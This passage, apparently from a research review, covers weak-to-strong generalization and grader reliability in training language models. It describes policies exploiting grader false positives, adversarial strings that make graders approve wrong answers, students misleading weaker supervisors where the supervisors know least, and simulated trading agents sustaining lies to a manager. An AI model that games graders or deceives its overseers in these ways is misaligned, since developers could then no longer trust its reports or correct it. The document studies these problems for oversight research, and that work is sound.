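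With the error rates in the example, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.4% to 71.2%, compared with 74.3% under perfect grading. Llama-3.2-1B rose from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% it reached with perfect grading. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but variation between runs could explain the Llama result too.

They also tested it with real reward models, whose errors were not added deliberately. Accuracy improved by 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K and by 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming problems. The reward models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and the policies had about 1 billion or fewer, so no grader in this experiment was smaller than its policy.

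The correction requires a set of trusted answers. On GSM8K, the team set aside 20% of the training problems, about 1,500, to estimate the error rates. It made the wrong answers for this test by altering numbers in correct ones. A trained policy's mistakes may be harder to spot than these, which would make the estimated false-positive rate too low.

Forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It can give accepted responses a weight of $\rho^-$ and rejected ones a weight of $\rho^- - 1$, or +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right response and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one. On average, training doesn't reinforce or penalize right responses, and it makes wrong ones less likely. Gupta and Joshi report that a developer can estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rule's rejections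 to a small model. In an experiment where the checker rejected right answers in certain formats, the policy scored 31.2 with forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Both methods assume the error rates are the same for every question. Suppose one question in ten has a wrong answer key. The average false-negative rate is 10%, but it is 0% on nine questions and 100% on the tenth. On that tenth question, both methods still give the wrong answer that matches the key a higher score than the right answer, and backward correction also strengthens the mistaken update.

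Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction failed on this kind of error, even with the true error rates, when Zhu and Kang trained a policy on its own wrong answers. Only rechecking the answer key worked. Nobody has tested either correction on a false positive that the policy can learn to exploit.

### Audits and patches

A wrong answer that the grader accepts gets the same score as a right one, so nothing in the scores separates them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that what a developer can observe during training is, in general, not enough to detect accepted errors. Nor is it enough to guarantee that training will reduce them without losing correct responses. (A warning sign such as the self-internalization gap may still work in particular cases.)

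Their remedy is to audit some of the responses for correctness and use the results to make errors that the grader accepts less likely and correct responses more likely. This worked in their experiments, including one with a language model. But the correction has to outweigh the reward that the policy earns from the errors. Egashira and colleagues' tests with an exact checker fit this, since preventing a collapse took far more frequent checks than easing a plateau.

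Retraining a grader can close an exploit once a developer has found it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of strings that made a grader approve wrong answers. Fine-tuning the grader to reject these strings cut average false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses the strings had caused. But a new search found other strings that the retrained graders accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. A policy that trains for long enough may carry out a similar search by trial and error.

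### Arguments from a stronger model

A stronger model can also help a weak grader by pointing out what is wrong with an answer. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes a way to do this through debate. Over several rounds, one model defends a proposed answer to a science question and another attacks it. The weak supervisor reads their final arguments and labels the answer, and the strong student is fine-tuned on the labels.

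*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how much this kind of help improves the verdicts themselves. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model gave the verdict. For comparison, the weaker model also gave verdicts when given only the solver's argument. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles, all of which a program could check. The table shows how the critic changed the weaker model's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on right and wrong solutions.

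| Solver and critic | Weaker grader | Problems | Change in macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes are within the noise. In the three pairs where the critic helped, it lowered the false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed the false-negative rate. A critic can give the grader something specific to check, such as an input that makes a program fail.

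In those three pairs, but not in the other two, the critic was better than the grader at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the grader checked the critic's claims instead of only summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to separate the effect of these two conditions from that of general ability, but a developer can test for both conditions before training. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provides most of the benefit with less compute.

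Elasky and colleagues didn't train a policy on these verdicts. A policy trained on them might learn to write wrong solutions that the critic also misses, and debate doesn't protect against mistakes that both strong models make. The gains may also look larger than they would against ordinary grading, because a grader that hears only the solver's side is more likely to agree with the solver.

A developer can instead train the solver to be easier to check. In work from 2024, Kirchner and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to write solutions that a small grader could evaluate. Elasky and colleagues, who cite this work, note that the training rewards clear reasoning rather than true conclusions, so it makes errors easier to see but not necessarily rarer.

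### Improving the grader along with the policy

A developer can also build a new grader as the policy improves, as NVIDIA did with its Ultra model. This is possible even when the policy is the developer's strongest model, because each new grader can be built from the latest policy.

A grader built from the policy may miss the same errors the policy does, as may have happened when Qwen3 8B graded a policy that had started as the same model. A new grader therefore needs testing on the current policy's responses, using trusted labels from another source.

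## Do these experiments tell us how people could supervise more capable models?

These experiments give some reason for optimism, but they leave out two things that could make supervising more capable models much harder. A future model may be able to predict its human supervisors' judgements very accurately, and it may have abilities that no person has ever demonstrated. The experiments also mostly measure average accuracy, which reveals little about rare mistakes.

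In the analogy, the small model stands for people and the large one for a system whose work they can't fully judge. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. People couldn't reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run, or whether the assistant was answering questions about it honestly. The experiments reproduce one feature of that situation, a supervisor less capable than its student, on tasks where researchers know the right answers and can measure the result.

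Burns and colleagues argue that training only has to get the student to use what it already knows. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should also have some idea of whether the code follows the instructions. They found some evidence for this inside the models. On a group of language tasks, a simple classifier trained on correct labels identified the right answer from a large model's internal activations 72% of the time. Fine-tuning the large model on a weak supervisor's flawed labels made the right answer easier to find, and the same kind of classifier then reached 78%. The results of Yao and colleagues also fit this explanation, since their students beat the supervisor only after enough pretraining.

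The long-term plan is to draw out a few abilities that matter for safety, such as spotting security holes in code, and use them to align a model that can do alignment research. In this plan, Burns and colleagues assume, among other things, that a pretrained model won't already have long-term goals that lead it to deceive its trainers. They also assume that the first model able to do this research will be only moderately superhuman, perhaps four orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond its supervisor.

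### Easy imitation and leaked answers

A model trained on human text becomes good at predicting what people will say. If people then train it on their own judgements, it may learn to predict those judgements instead of giving its own best answer. Paul Christiano and colleagues raised this worry in 2022, and they call a model that predicts human judgements in this way a human simulator. Their work was theoretical and looked at how to get a model to reveal what it knows even under worst-case assumptions, a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge.

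Suppose reviewers label programs as safe or unsafe, and they miss a certain kind of hidden flaw. An honest model would call a program with that flaw unsafe, while a human simulator, which predicts what the reviewers would say, would call it safe. The two models give the same answer on every program the reviewers judge correctly, so those labels can't be used to distinguish them. Only the simulator matches the labels on the programs the reviewers misjudge. Training can therefore produce the honest model only if honesty is easier to learn than simulating the reviewers, or if training stops before the model has fitted the reviewers' mistakes.

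Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency. Their experiments probably understate it, because their large models had learned to predict human writing, not the errors of small language models. The larger students copied fewer of those errors. When they made copying trivial by putting the supervisor's verdict in the prompt, ordinary fine-tuning recovered almost none of the gap. The confidence loss did little better, with an average PGR of 4.6%, although it still helped on several tasks. This test is extreme because a real model would have to work out what its supervisor thinks.

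The other problem is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining data probably included simple science questions much like those in the experiments, along with answers written by people. A superhuman model's pretraining data won't include superhuman answers, so its best abilities may be harder to draw out. The AlexNet experiment was a partial check, because its strong vision models were pretrained on images without labels and still did better than AlexNet. But the task was to classify photographs that people had already labelled, so it didn't test knowledge beyond what people have.

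People could also label only the cases they understand and hope the model applies what it learns to harder ones. Burns and colleagues tried this in chess by fine-tuning models on the correct answers to puzzles that people find easy. The models improved on the average puzzle, and often on puzzles somewhat harder than the ones they trained on. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than models with no fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well across the full range of difficulty.

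Size may also be too narrow a measure of a model's strength. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lets the strong model decide when it needs weak labels. The paper notes that its models differ only in size, while future ones may also differ in reasoning and planning. Burns and colleagues suggest testing the analogy with human supervisors, for example by having third-graders supervise the strongest current models.

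### When can a large model copy a small one?

A larger model that can represent everything a smaller one can won't necessarily copy it exactly, however many labels it gets. Abram Demski (2025) gives an example in *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*. Suppose a small model thinks that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and gives each possibility a 50% chance. Labels drawn from it one at a time will look random, such as HTTHT. A larger model might include both of those hypotheses but have none for a fair coin, in which case it can't reproduce the labels.

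A model with those beliefs would produce all heads or all tails in a single long sample, but the training data consists of many separate samples, which together form a mixture. Demski had already noted this when a reader objected that the model would never produce a mixture. To imitate the small model, the larger one has to represent the small model's uncertainty as well as its hypotheses. Demski compares this to emulating an old games console, which takes a much more powerful machine than the original.

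The same argument implies that the student should start imitating its supervisor's mistakes again once the capability gap is large enough. A far more capable student can model those mistakes, and with enough labels it will learn them. Demski adds that copying would be easier if the student's pretraining data had included a lot of the supervisor's output. This is already true of human supervisors, because pretraining data is largely human writing.

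Demski also expects a ceiling. If weak labels work by steering the student towards the closest good behaviour in its pretraining data, the student should perform about as well as the best of that data, which in many fields means the best human work. The way the network generalises might take it further. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems might too, but Burns and colleagues expect abilities gained that way to be harder to draw out.

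Demski proposes treating each weak label as limited evidence. Suppose the student puts the odds that a statement is true at 9 to 1, and the supervisor labels it false. Taking the label as fact would cut the probability to zero, while halving the odds would leave them at 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. If every label counted this much, the student would still learn to imitate the supervisor given unlimited labels, so the weight of each new label must shrink fast enough to keep their total influence bounded. Demski hasn't tested this and doesn't expect it to help with superhuman performance or unfamiliar data.

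### Mistakes where the supervisor knows least

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied where a student goes wrong when a second goal conflicts with its supervisor's labels. A weak model labelled which of two responses was less harmful, and a stronger student model trained on those labels. In some runs, the student also received a reward for harmful choices it already leaned towards. In others, it also trained on data about helpfulness.

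The researchers then looked for test cases that the student got right without the second goal and wrong with it. Their "deception score" is the share of these new errors on which the strong model knows the answer and the supervisor doesn't. A model counts as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gives the correct answer a probability of at least 75%.

In the reward-modelling experiments, which used models from GPT-2 to OPT-6.7B, the scores were around 20% or higher, with some above 50%, and they rose as the gap in ability between student and supervisor widened. Some of these students still beat their supervisors on overall accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

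The score's name suggests intent, but the score measures only where errors fall. If 40% of the test cases are ones that only the strong model knows, about 40% of the new errors would fall there by chance. Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than this share as the student got stronger, and concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive. A simpler explanation is that the supervisor's labels are least reliable on the questions it doesn't know, so training on them does the least to keep the student's answers correct there. A competing goal would change those answers first, even if the student didn't know what its supervisor knew.

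The results of two attempted remedies fit this explanation. Training only on the supervisor's correct, confident labels didn't lower the score, presumably because it left the student with no labels on the questions its supervisor didn't know. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model lowered the score somewhat, since that model could label some of those questions correctly. The pattern was similar without a second goal, but Yang and colleagues say they can't separate deception from ordinary label errors in that case. Either way, human supervisors would face much the same problem, because the student's mistakes would be concentrated where people are least able to notice them.

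In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) studied confident mistakes without adding a second goal. They measured the share of a student's errors on which the student was confident while its supervisor was close to 50–50, across four combinations of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on two preference datasets. The best warning sign they found was how widely the student's confidence varied. Part of this link follows from the definition, because a student whose confidence always stays near 50% can't make a confident mistake.

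Their theory also shows how much the misfit bound depends on its assumptions. The more general limit they derive on the student's error is

$$\left(\sqrt{\text{supervisor's error}} + \sqrt{\text{misfit}}\right)^2$$

With the earlier figures of 0.30 for the supervisor's error and 0.08 for the misfit, the student's error could be as high as 0.69, compared with at most 0.22 under the misfit bound.

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *When Agents Collude*. They put models in a simulated trading firm, gave them inside information about a merger, and had a manager ask what they had known. To make the larger models more honest, they first trained a small model from the same family on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading. The larger model then wrote its own responses, and training pulled its token probabilities towards the small model's. In one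 test, where teams of agents had ethical instructions but the firm's survival was at stake, the share of runs in which they kept up a lie under questioning fell from 80% to 3%.

The larger models had also been fine-tuned directly for honesty, which by itself lowered this rate from 62% to 30% on average across all the tests. The small model had all the knowledge it needed, because the inside information was in plain view. The experiment suggests that a weaker model can pass on a habit of honesty, but it doesn't test lies that the weaker model couldn't recognise.

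### Unfamiliar cases and misleading patterns

People may also have to judge work unlike anything they have seen. The study of reward models on unfamiliar preferences tested students outside their training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) instead had supervisors label data unfamiliar to the supervisors themselves, which they compare to a radiologist reading scans from a different machine. With distorted photographs, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of distortion.

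Supervision on unfamiliar data worked better with text. In one test, a supervisor trained on preferences about helpfulness labelled data about harmlessness for the student. When GPT-4o compared the models' responses, the student had a win rate of 61.4%, against 59.8% for the supervisor and 67.0% for a strong model trained on correct labels. The PGR was therefore 22%, almost the same as the 23% when the supervisor had trained on harmlessness, though the student had three times as much data when the supervisor had trained on helpfulness.

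Jeon and colleagues got better results by using several supervisors. The student starts with examples they all agree on, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. This raised the PGR on the harmlessness data to 59%, and in the image experiments the student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without seeing any correct labels. But in most of these experiments the supervisors differed only in their random starting points. Human experts may share training and assumptions, and when they all make the same mistake, the method treats it as a reliable label.

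A supervisor can also be right for the wrong reasons. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak classifier may rely on the background and mislabel a cow in a desert. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed how such misleading patterns affect a student. Let exceptions like the cow in a desert make up a fraction $\eta_\ell$ of the supervisor's training data, $\eta_u$ of the student's and $\eta_t$ of the test data. If the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, the misleading pattern adds errors proportional to

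$$(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 \text{ for the supervisor} \quad\text{and}\quad (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2 \text{ for the student}$$

Suppose exceptions make up half of the test data and 40% of the supervisor's data. If they also make up 40% of the student's data, the student's error from this source is zero. If they make up only 10%, its error is proportional to (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09, nine times the supervisor's (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01. In the 10% case, when the pattern is strong enough, the student does worse than its supervisor however many labels it gets.

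Experiments on four image datasets broadly agreed. Although balanced data normally helps, giving the student a more balanced dataset reduced its gain when the supervisor had learned from data with few exceptions. The balanced dataset probably contained more of the cases that the supervisor tended to mislabel. Liu and colleagues then retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss more tolerant of wrong labels. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. All the models were image classifiers with frozen features, so the size of the effect may differ in language models.

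### Average results and rare errors

Burns and colleagues regard better supervision and better generalisation as complementary. With methods such as debate, the strong model helps its supervisor produce better labels, which leaves fewer errors for the student to overcome. Suppose people judge 80% of cases correctly, and this help raises their accuracy to 95%. A student that avoids half of its supervisor's errors would then reach 97.5% instead of 90%. The gains combine this way only if the two methods fail on different cases. If people and the helper both overlook a flaw, and the resulting label errors follow a pattern the student can learn, neither method will catch it.

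It is also unclear whether either approach will keep working as models improve. Graders tend to miss more of the mistakes that stronger models make, and one of the best automatically discovered training methods brought no measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

A student with high average accuracy can still make serious mistakes. Suppose it reviews programs and, once in every 10,000 reviews, wrongly approves a dangerous program of a kind that its supervisor would also have approved. A test on 1,000 programs has about a 90% chance of containing no such case, and a single one would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 tests with no failures. The developer would also need a trustworthy verdict on every program, which people can't supply if they can't judge the programs.

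The error also might not stay rare if the student then served as a grader in reinforcement learning, where a policy could learn to exploit it. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models but left training a policy against them to future work.
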